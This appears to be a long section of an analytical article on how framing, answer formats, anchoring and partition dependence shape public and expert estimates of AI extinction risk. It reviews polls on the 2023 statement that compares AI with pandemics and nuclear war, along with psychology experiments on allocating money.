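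### The same people, two ways of asking

The closest evidence about AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey, run as a comparison for the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. The median estimate was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he first wondered whether the specialists had added anything.

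The institute then went back to the same sample with a different form. Participants first saw ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | How many times lower |
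|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 15,000,000 ÷ 20 = 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 30,000,000 ÷ 50 = 600,000 |

On the second form, the median participant thought extinction from AI was a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. Under the rule *p* × *s* × *r*, the first number would make AI one of the largest problems in the world, while the second would put it below many minor household accidents, at least for someone who counts only people now alive.

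The change of form shifted the public's figure for extinction from AI by far more than specialists are known to disagree. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people chosen for their opposing views on AI risk. The worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%, a factor of 250. The change of form shifted the public's figure by a factor 2,400 times as large.

AI's share of the total estimated extinction risk hardly changed between the two forms, going from two-fifths on the first (2% out of 5%) to half on the second. This comparison is rough, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, but it suggests that people had some opinion about how AI compares with other causes of extinction and almost none about how large any of them is. The survey may therefore help with dividing a fixed budget among extinction risks, which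 depends on their relative sizes. It gives almost no guidance on whether to move money into that budget from road safety or malaria, because that depends on their absolute sizes.

### Why the survey does not isolate anchoring

The institute changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples. Either could have done most of the work.

One participant in an online discussion of the results thought the format alone would be enough to produce them. People mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and odds in settings such as lotteries. A 0.1% chance sounds low, while the same chance written as 1 in 1,000 sounds rather high. On this view, the percentage format also anchors answers, because someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" picks 1% or 2%. Another participant expected a list of very rare events to matter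 more than the switch to odds, and proposed a good test in which one group would see the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another would see odds with only common events, such as rolling a five or dying in a car accident. Nobody in the discussion reported having run it.

The same people also answered twice. When asked again, with a page of examples, participants may infer that their first answer was wrong, and some will change it to please the researchers.

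It is also unclear whether the examples biased people or taught them something. Karger leans towards the second explanation. He thinks most people have little feel for the difference between 1% and one in a million, and he mentioned Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, Khan said she had to be an optimist and offered about 15%.

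In the interview, Karger tried the method on Rodriguez, who first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Told that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that fatal allergies were probably more common than fatal lightning, and revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer is about 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of 1.4. She used the lightning figure as a reference point and reasoned about which side of it the answer lay. That took her well past it, which doesn't happen when people merely drift towards an anchor.

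That example involves only one person and one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method would help on average. A follow-up survey gives a reason for doubt. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several participants chose the lowest number still on it. They may have had no number in mind and only meant "as unlikely as anything here". If so, their answers depend on the lowest number the list includes.

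The survey listed AI alongside lightning and the presidency, and respondents' estimates were tiny. If people judge AI relative to whatever it is listed with, the 2023 statement should raise their estimates, because it lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war. No one has shown the same people both sets of comparisons, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Would experts shift as much?

The institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview in September 2024. In the online discussion, one of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on these groups, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and formed views before the tournament, and superforecasters are more used to handling probabilities.

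The critic who raised the problem accepted both points but replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. For example, if the new form lowered the superforecasters' median by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, compared with nearly six for the public, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 263,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 333,000. Both would then be close to the lifetime risk from lightning, and the gap between the two groups would almost disappear. These shifts are hypothetical, but nothing in the published results rules them out.

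Trained forecasters also seem to struggle with very low probabilities. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 XPT forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear war. Almost none of them can have thought these events strictly impossible. They had probably rounded down, and a "1 in X" format doesn't allow an answer of zero. Seven people cannot shift a median much, but others may have rounded up to 1% for the same reason.

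The critic seems right that this is worth testing on experts, because officials and journalists cite experts' figures far more than the public's. The employee is probably right about the direction, since someone who has defended 3% for four months is unlikely to write 1 in 30 million the next day.

Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, said that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but give it too much weight once a researcher asks them to think about it. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters could judge such events consistently, and whether they were accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. It also wanted to try asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. One reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking for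 the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down. He also suspected that most errors are overestimates, because people who mean 0.000001% will say 0.001% far more often than the reverse.

A year later, Karger said that Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator, was leading a large experiment on how to ask about low and middling probabilities. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether that would last. The institute does not appear to have published the full results. In November 2025, one of the researchers behind its newer survey panel on AI wrote online that the panel included tests of framing and that more would follow. The size of the effect on experts therefore remains unknown.

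### Partition dependence

A list can change probabilities without containing any numbers. Partition dependence is the tendency to spread probability or money evenly over whatever categories are presented, so that new categories give new answers. (The effect on money is a separate matter, because people can want an even split for reasons of fairness.)

Fox and Clemen (2005) studied the effect on probability in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They proposed that a person begins by giving every listed event the same chance, and then adjusts for what they know, but not far enough. A weighted average expresses the idea:

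judged probability = λ(1/*n*) + (1 − λ)*p*

Here *n* is the number of categories, *p* is the estimate that the person's evidence supports, and λ is the weight the person gives to the even split, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (evidence ignored).

Suppose a survey asks what will first kill a tenth of humanity this century and offers four answers: AI, a pandemic, nuclear war, or no such event. Assume these cover every possibility. An even split would give each answer 25%. If a participant's evidence supports 2% for AI and λ is 0.3, the judged probability is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.5% + 1.4% = 8.9%, more than four times what the evidence supports.

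Changing only the number of categories changes the answer:

| Number of categories (*n*) | Share from the even split | Share from evidence | Judged probability of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 3% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Adding other dangers to the list therefore lowers the estimate for AI, and with more than 50 categories the estimate falls below the 2% that the evidence supports. Splitting AI into several categories raises the total for AI. If the survey replaced "AI" with accidents, misuse and loss of control, three of the six categories would be about AI. Their total would be 0.3 × 3/6 + 0.7 × 2% = 16.4%, although the participant has learned nothing new.

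The model also makes unequal risks look more alike. Suppose the evidence supports a 4% chance each for a pandemic and nuclear war, 2% for AI and 90% for no catastrophe. With four categories, the judged figures are 10.3% for each of the first two, 8.9% for AI and 70.5% for no catastrophe. A pandemic is twice as likely as AI on the evidence but is judged only 1.16 times as likely. The judged chance of some catastrophe is 29.5%, compared with 10% on the evidence. Someone answering such a question could therefore come to believe that the three dangers were "on a par" without seeing any argument that they are.

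Fox and Clemen found the effect in five studies, for separate events and for continuous quantities. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it did not disappear even among leading experts in decision analysis, who elicit such numbers professionally. The paper builds on a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, who gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers left out some of the reasons, people moved too little of the missing probability to "all other problems". Fox and Clemen also considered whether listed events come to mind more easily, whether the categories were ambiguous, and whether participants were trying to please the experimenter, but none of these explained all their results.

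More recent work shows the same pattern in estimates of fact. Bogard, West and Fox (2026), in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, asked 165 Americans how the country's wealth is divided among five groups. Half saw five equal fifths of the population. The other half also saw five groups, but the researchers had split the richest fifth into three and merged some of the rest. Estimates of what the richest fifth owns were 28.5 percentage points higher in the second version, entirely because of where the researchers had drawn the boundaries. Like probabilities, wealth shares have to add up to 100%, and participants apparently fell back on an even split for both.

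The model applies to categories that are exclusive (no two can happen together) and exhaustive (one of them must happen). The three risks in the 2023 statement, pandemics, nuclear war and AI, are neither. An AI might help someone make a pathogen, and the century might pass without any of the three. The statement also doesn't ask readers to give the risks probabilities that add up to 100%. Partition dependence is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, but it is only a loose analogy for what happens when someone reads the statement.

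### The missing experiment

From 2024 to 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised test of the statement with and without its comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war. Such a test would be cheap to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of five texts, then ask everyone the same questions.

| Text | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | A baseline |
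| The sentence, ending at "global priority" | The effect of raising extinction from AI at all |
| The same, with "alongside other societal-scale risks" but no examples | The effect of the category |
| The full sentence | The effect of naming pandemics and nuclear war |
| The sentence with milder companions, such as power cuts and computer viruses | Whether it matters which companions people see |

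The effect in dispute is the difference between responses to the full sentence and responses to the version that ends at "global priority". Participants should estimate the chance of extinction and of a lesser catastrophe from AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and say how much priority each deserves. All three risks should be included because the list could make nuclear war seem more speculative, as well as making AI seem more like nuclear war. If the full sentence raised AI's priority but not its estimated probability, the complaint that the list makes people overestimate the risk would be wrong, though the list might still distort budgets.

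Half of each group should answer in percentages and half as "1 in X". If the effect appeared in only one format, it would probably reflect how people use numbers rather than what they believe. The wording of the outcome has to stay fixed, since that may matter too. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes an earlier survey of American online workers designed to check whether "go extinct" and "be wiped out" lead to different estimates.

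How many people would it take? Answers to such questions spread over several orders of magnitude, so researchers would compare logarithms. The usual formula for the size of each group, with a 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

group size = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ the difference to detect. If σ is two orders of magnitude, which is a guess, and the aim is to detect a doubling (δ = 0.3), each group needs about 700 people, and the five need 3,500. Bogard and colleagues recruited 3,599 for their nine experiments. (Answers of zero have no logarithm, so the researchers would have to set a floor in advance or compare ranks.)

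Experts are harder to recruit than the public, but it is possible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI systems will have experiences, used two answer formats. One asked for the probability by a fixed date, and the other asked for the date at which a fixed probability would be reached. On one question, 269 AI researchers answered in the first format and 248 in the second. With two groups of that size and the same guess for σ, a study could detect a threefold change in estimates of extinction risk. It could not reliably detect a subtle influence, but it could easily detect one close to the public's factor of 600,000.

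It would also help to know which risks people compare AI with when nobody gives them a list. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain to name, in their own words, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A separate group in the experiment could answer the same question. If participants already think of nuclear war and pandemics without prompting, a statement that groups AI with those risks should affect them less.

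None of this would show whether a shift makes estimates more accurate, since nobody knows the true probability of extinction from AI. Karger's approach is to practise on rare events whose frequency is on record. Researchers could ask one group for the chance of dying from a bee sting after a sentence that lists stings with murder and plane crashes, and another group after a sentence that lists them with falling fridges. If the first group's estimates were further from the recorded figure of 1 in 50,000 than the second group's, that would be a reason to suspect that frightening comparisons also distort estimates of the risk from AI.

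## Do people who agree with the statement also rank AI with nuclear war?

Pollsters asked Americans about the 2023 statement within days of its publication, and most agreed with it. But when pollsters have asked people to choose among dangers, far fewer have chosen AI than nuclear war.

### How many people agree

The earliest poll is in Jamie E and Moss (2023), *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety). On 2 and 3 June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed the full statement to 2,407 US adults and adjusted the results to match the population. An estimated 59% agreed with it, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The poll also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, and an estimated 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

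In the June poll, an estimated 68% of people worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, compared with 71% in April, before the statement. A randomly chosen person from the June poll had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the April poll, where 50% would mean no difference. Several days of headlines about extinction had barely changed people's daily worry. But low worry doesn't by itself show that people rank AI below nuclear war. The pollsters didn't ask how much people worried about anything else, and many people who fear nuclear war presumably don't think about it most days.

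Three other groups have answered the same wording:

| Who answered | When | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk on AI extinction | March 2026 | 89 | 93% before, 96% after |

The 70% comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, a press release about a survey that the polling company YouGov conducted for the institute. The institute is a think tank that advocates AI regulation, and it described its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI. A sponsor can affect results by choosing the questions and their order. The release also gives two different figures, 83% and 86%, for the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Still,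 the independent June poll also found a majority, and some of the difference between the polls may come from asking voters instead of all adults.

Agreement was much lower, at 40%, in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), though students who had taken a class on AI agreed more often than the rest. When students described their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words, 44 answers were about job losses and nine were about extinction. The abstract says the 40% wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated with "the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war". The students had agreed only to the word "alongside", so the abstract makes their view sound stronger, as journalists did with the statement in 2023.

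The highest agreement figures are from Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after the event, agreement rose from 93% to 96% and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

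Because 93% already agreed at the start, the rise in strong agreement is the more useful number, and it amounts to about 11 people. Everyone surveyed had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. About half of the roughly 180 people present didn't complete both surveys, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The result suggests that an hour of argument can strengthen a view people already hold, but it provides very little evidence about the general public.

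### When people have to choose

In April 2023, six weeks before the statement, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. A pandemic got 8% and AI got 4%, the lowest of the five specific causes, which also included an asteroid impact.

Nobody appears to have asked the same people both this question and whether they agree with the statement, but the two polls allow a rough calculation. If opinions about the most likely cause of extinction hadn't changed by June, people who picked AI would account for at most 4 of the 59 percentage points who agreed with the statement, even if all of them agreed. At least 55/59 of those who agreed, or 93%, would then have put some other cause first.

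AI scores much higher when people rate each danger separately. In the same month, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes of extinction. About 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 66% for nuclear weapons, 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. Nuclear weapons worried about 1.4 times as many people as AI did. In the single-choice poll, where people concerned about both could pick only one, nuclear war got more than ten times as many votes as AI.

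Even fewer people choose AI when the question doesn't mention it. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name three causes of extinction in their own words. Climate change was mentioned by 58%, nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction by 42%, pandemics by 37% and AI by 9%. A year earlier, 17% of respondents to a YouGov survey had picked AI from a list of causes, from which they could choose up to three. Most people in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while those using the list seem to have chosen about two on average, so every cause should have been more common in 2024. Climate change rose from 38% to 58%, but AI fell by almost half.

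The researchers offered two explanations. People may not think of extinction from AI until somebody suggests it, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly. In either case, a list that includes AI makes the risk easier to name, which was one of the Center for AI Safety's aims for its statement.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Since 2016, YouGov has asked the British public to choose up to three likely causes of extinction. It published the first results in *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause* and repeated the question in January 2022 (YouGov, 2022). After the statement came out, YouGov reported a jump in concern about AI in *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). It asked Americans a similar question twice in 2025, in August for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and in late September for *The Rapture* (2025).

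| Poll | Nuclear war | AI | Gap in points | AI as a share of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 | 38% | 5% | 33 | 13% |
| Britain, early 2022 | 43% | 7% | 36 | 16% |
| Britain, 2023 | 55% | 17% | 38 | 31% |
| US, August 2025 | 55% | 16% | 39 | 29% |
| US, September 2025 | 51% | 12% | 39 | 24% |

The share of Britons who chose AI more than doubled between early 2022 and 2023, but nuclear war's share rose by 12 points, so the gap between them grew slightly. Nuclear war probably gained because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. AI still gained ground proportionally, from about a sixth of nuclear war's share to almost a third. It is impossible to tell how much the statement contributed, because ChatGPT also came out between the two polls.

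The American drop from 16% to 12% could be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of almost four points. In September, AI ranked slightly below a religious apocalypse, but respondents had just answered ten questions about the Bible and the end of the world, which may have put that cause in their minds.

In September 2026 the warnings became much more specific. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. About two-thirds of Americans then saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).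 At the end of the month, 73% said they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Concern was already high before these warnings. SmarterArticles also reports that in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

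All of these questions are about AI alone, so they can't show whether AI has gained on nuclear war. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey that does compare fears, Chapman University's annual study of American fears. People were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. This reverses the order in the extinction polls, where climate change had been well ahead of AI, but someone can fear that AI will take their job without ranking it higher as an extinction risk. Nobody appears to have repeated YouGov's extinction ranking since the September warnings, so it is unclear whether the warnings narrowed the gap between AI and nuclear war.

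Up to the summer of 2026, voters who expected AI to cause extinction also rarely named it as a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI. Most of the voters who named AI must therefore have had other reasons. In earlier American surveys collected by the research group AI Impacts, less than 1% considered AI the most important political issue.

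### Why both answers can be sincere

Some of the gap comes from reading too much into the phrase "a global priority". Agreeing with the statement only means that reducing the risk of extinction from AI clears whatever bar a person has for priorities. A hundred people could all rank AI tenth among the world's problems and still agree, if each thinks the world should have at least ten priorities. Someone who ranks AI first might disagree, perhaps because they think pandemics are much less serious and shouldn't be listed alongside it. So we can't tell from the percentage who agree what else clears the bar or by how much.

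The extinction rankings don't measure priority either. They show which cause respondents think is most likely, and likelihood is only the *p* in the rule *p* × *s* × *r*. The XPT's superforecasters considered nuclear war the likelier danger but gave AI a larger share of an extra $10,000. An ordinary person could reason the same way, although it seems unlikely that many do.

People also judge options differently when they compare them directly (joint evaluation) than when they judge each one alone (separate evaluation). In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 and $27.

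Hsee attributes this to some features being hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Seeing a second dictionary gives people something to compare the number of entries with. Two years later he found a similar reversal with dinner sets. People who saw only one set offered $33 for 24 intact pieces and $23 for the same 24 pieces plus 7 more intact ones and 9 broken ones. Those who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one. In 2018 a large replication project confirmed a related result, that people judging one gift at a time think a $45 scarf is more generous than a $55 coat.

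With AI, extinction would be the torn cover, which anyone can see is bad, and its probability would be the number of entries, which means little to most people without something to compare it with. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from AI in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The voters considered existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, much less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging. If people asked about AI alone respond mainly to the damage, and consider likelihood only when nuclear war is a rival answer, they would widely agree with the statement but rank AI low.

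That is an inference from Hsee's studies of dictionaries and dinner plates, because nobody seems to have run the same design on these dangers. The statement also doesn't fit separate evaluation neatly, because it gives people nuclear war and pandemics to compare AI with but doesn't require them to choose. A government setting a budget does have to choose, so the ranking polls are closer to its problem, even if they measure the wrong quantity.

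Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence. In experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, published in 1981, about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of a second group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. These add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with both claims.

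Rethink Priorities asked about both agreement and support, and randomised the order of the answers. Randomising guards against people who pick whichever answer comes first. Neither step can detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts forward, because approving of the statement was the agreeable response in both versions. A better check would be to ask half the sample whether extinction from AI should be a lower priority than pandemics and nuclear war. If 40% agreed with that too, the 59% would be much weaker evidence that people hold the view in the statement.

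Respondents can also agree without accepting any tradeoff, because the question doesn't mention a tax, a delayed medicine or a smaller pandemic budget. Climate polling gives some idea of how much this can matter. In a 2018 American survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 57% of respondents would support adding $1 a month to electricity bills to combat climate change, but 23% would support adding $40. No comparable set of questions about AI extinction seems to exist.

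Jamie E and Moss warned that people who agree with the statement may not back policies that would make AI a comparable priority to pandemics or nuclear weapons, and that people may back action on AI without thinking it is comparable. The April poll supports the second point. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate it, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 51% supported a pause on some AI research. Campaigners for regulation may therefore not need the public to rank AI with nuclear war.

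### Which comparisons people accept

Risk communication researchers have argued for decades about when it is acceptable to compare one danger with another. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for chemical plant managers who had to explain emissions to their neighbours. It sorted comparisons into five ranks, from those they expected people to accept most readily to those likely to cause offence. The AI examples below do not come from the manual.

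| Rank | Type of comparison | An equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, against a standard, or as estimated by different people | Expert estimates of extinction risk in 2022 and 2026 |
| 2 | Acting or not acting, alternative solutions, the same risk elsewhere | Releasing a model now or after six more months of tests |
| 3 | Average and peak risk, or one source of a harm and all its sources | AI's share of the total risk of extinction |
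| 4 | Risk and cost, risk and benefit, or different causes of the same harm | AI and nuclear war as causes of extinction |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | AI and driving |

The manual's main warning was about comparing unrelated risks. A manager who tells residents that the plant is safer than smoking or driving is likely to make them angry. They choose to drive and benefit from it, but nobody asked them about the plant, and they suspect the manager of telling them which risks they should accept. The manual's tables of everyday risks carry a warning that using the figures for comparisons could damage the manager's credibility.

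Readers who see AI, pandemics and nuclear war as three ways for humanity to end would put the 2023 statement in the fourth rank, and those who see them as unrelated would put it in the fifth. Based on the manual, either rank would imply a poor reception, which is hard to reconcile with 59% agreement.

The ranking has done badly in tests. In 1990 Emilie Roth and colleagues asked four different groups of people to judge 14 example statements from the manual, and found no correlation between their ratings and the ranks. Slovic and two colleagues reasonably objected that people calmly reading about an invented plant differ from residents in a dispute with a real one. So in 2003 Branden Johnson repeated the study with conflict written into the scenario, and he also found little support for the ranking.

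So there isn't good evidence that audiences accept some types of comparison and reject others as manipulation. The purpose and the speaker may matter more. The plant manager uses a comparison to ask for less concern, which serves the company. The statement's signatories ask for more concern, and most of them don't obviously benefit from it. The exceptions are the heads of AI companies, in whom sceptical columnists saw a commercial motive. On this reasoning, audiences should be less suspicious of the same sentence when it comes from a disarmament official than from a chief executive, although nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

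Psychologists have better evidence on why people fear some risks far more than their death tolls suggest. In studies from the late 1970s, Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had people rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts' judgments followed expected deaths quite closely, but the public's depended heavily on what the researchers called dread, a combination of lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and unfairly shared risks. A second dimension was how new, invisible and poorly understood a hazard seemed. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

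Nuclear war is about as dreaded as a danger can be. Extinction from AI would also be catastrophic and outside most people's control, and it is much less familiar, so it should score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Dread affects what people want done about a danger as well as how big they think it is, which may be why many people want AI regulated though few think it the most likely cause of extinction. Listing AI with nuclear war might add to the dread, or it might add little if people already dread AI for other reasons.

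Tests of messages about AI risk give some idea of how much wording can affect responses. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities compared its own question about a pause in AI research with three versions from YouGov. Support in YouGov's versions ranged only from 58% to 61%, even though one mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause and one included an argument against a pause. Rethink Priorities' question, which referred to "some" technology leaders and gave the opposing view of others, found 51% support. Because these were separate surveys with different samples, the wording may not explain the whole difference. Other experiments have used headlines about AI catastrophe, but mainly to test whether such headlines distract people from present-day harms.

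## Does a shared list lead people to divide money evenly?

None of these polls had people divide a fixed sum among AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Psychologists have studied how people divide student aid, charitable donations and company budgets. They found that people start from an even split and then adjust it, as they do with probabilities.

Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, argue that people first mentally sort options into groups, then lean towards an even split across the groups. Readers of the 2023 statement could therefore divide money differently depending on whether they see three dangers, or AI on one side and "other societal-scale risks" on the other.

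### Student aid and charities

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked graduate students at Duke University how to divide financial aid among applicants in six family income brackets. Some students saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one above it, while others saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The researchers told the students that the brackets were arbitrary. Students who saw five low brackets gave 95.9% of the money to families with incomes of $75,000 or less, while those who saw one low bracket gave them 47.7%.

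In another of their studies, people divided an imaginary donation among five charitable funds, one international and four local. The international fund got 21% on average when the form listed all five side by side, and 55% when the form grouped the four local funds under a single "local" heading. Even splits would have given it 20% and 50%, so people stayed close to an even split in both cases.

Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the student aid study with 121 people at Wesleyan University in Connecticut. They expected a weaker effect there because the university had recently begun to consider applicants' ability to pay in admissions, students had protested, and more than half of the participants received aid themselves. But the result was almost the same as at Duke. Participants gave 94.7% of the aid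 to families with incomes of $75,000 or less in one version and 49.4% in the other. Those on financial aid were just as sensitive to the brackets as those who weren't.

The averages for each row of the form show what people were doing:

| Row on the form | Version with five low brackets | Version with one low bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (poorest) | 32.6% | 49.4% |
| 2 | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.7% |
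| 4 | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| 6 (richest) | 5.3% | 2.2% |

The second row got the same share in both versions, although it stood for families with incomes of $15,000 to $30,000 in one and $75,000 to $85,000 in the other. People seem to have reduced the shares in a similar way down whatever six rows they saw. They gave more to the families they thought needed it most instead of dividing the money evenly, but the amount each income group got depended on the brackets. By analogy, someone who thinks AI is the gravest of three dangers would probably still give it the most money, but the length of the list would affect the amount.

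One possible explanation for the effect is that participants reasonably took the brackets as a clue about who applies for aid. Xing and colleagues tested this with another 98 people, who saw both sets of brackets and assigned themselves to one by the last digit of their student number. These participants could see that the choice of brackets had nothing to do with the applicants, but the effect still appeared.

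### How well the effect holds up

Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, ran a larger replication with 607 Americans recruited online, after registering the methods in advance. The effects are in standard deviations, which compare the gap between two groups with the spread inside each group. The student aid effect fell from 3.54 in the original to 2.12, which is still very large. The charity effect fell from 1.34 to 0.43. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 means a random person who saw the grouped form gives more to the international fund than a random person who saw the flat list about 62% of the time. With no effect, this would be 50%.

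The charity study is the closer match for a list of dangers because both involve choosing among causes. The replication changed that study by replacing the funds local to Duke's home town with American ones. Leonardo Cohen, a reviewer whose comments appear in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), warned that people feel more loyalty to their own community than to a whole country. He also expected the grouped form to confuse people, who divided 100% between national and international funds and then another 100% among the national ones. Either problem could have changed the size of the effect, so it may not be 0.43 for other causes.

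Fox and colleagues reported that partition dependence was weaker among people with more experience of the options and among people with stronger preferences. Their evidence on experience came from a study of wine choices that measured expertise by how many bottles people had consumed. Li also found partition dependence in wine choices, but no sign that expertise reduced it. Together with the Wesleyan result, these findings give little reason to assume that officials or specialists are immune, though nobody in these studies set budgets for a living.

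Another of the original experiments has failed to replicate. Fox and colleagues had reported that the way candies were spread across bowls influenced which ones people took. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, tested this in three experiments with 300 children and adults and found no effect in adults, even when they copied the original closely. Just putting options in separate containers doesn't reliably change what people pick.

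A list can also influence people when they can't divide the money. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein let people choose one of six charities to receive $10. Three helped animals and three protected the environment. When the menu listed the animal charities separately and put the environmental ones together on one line, 85% chose an animal charity. When the menu grouped the animal charities instead, 53% did. A preference for even shares can't explain this difference, because each person could pick only one charity. In later experiments, the researchers found that people read the layout as a hint about what others usually choose.

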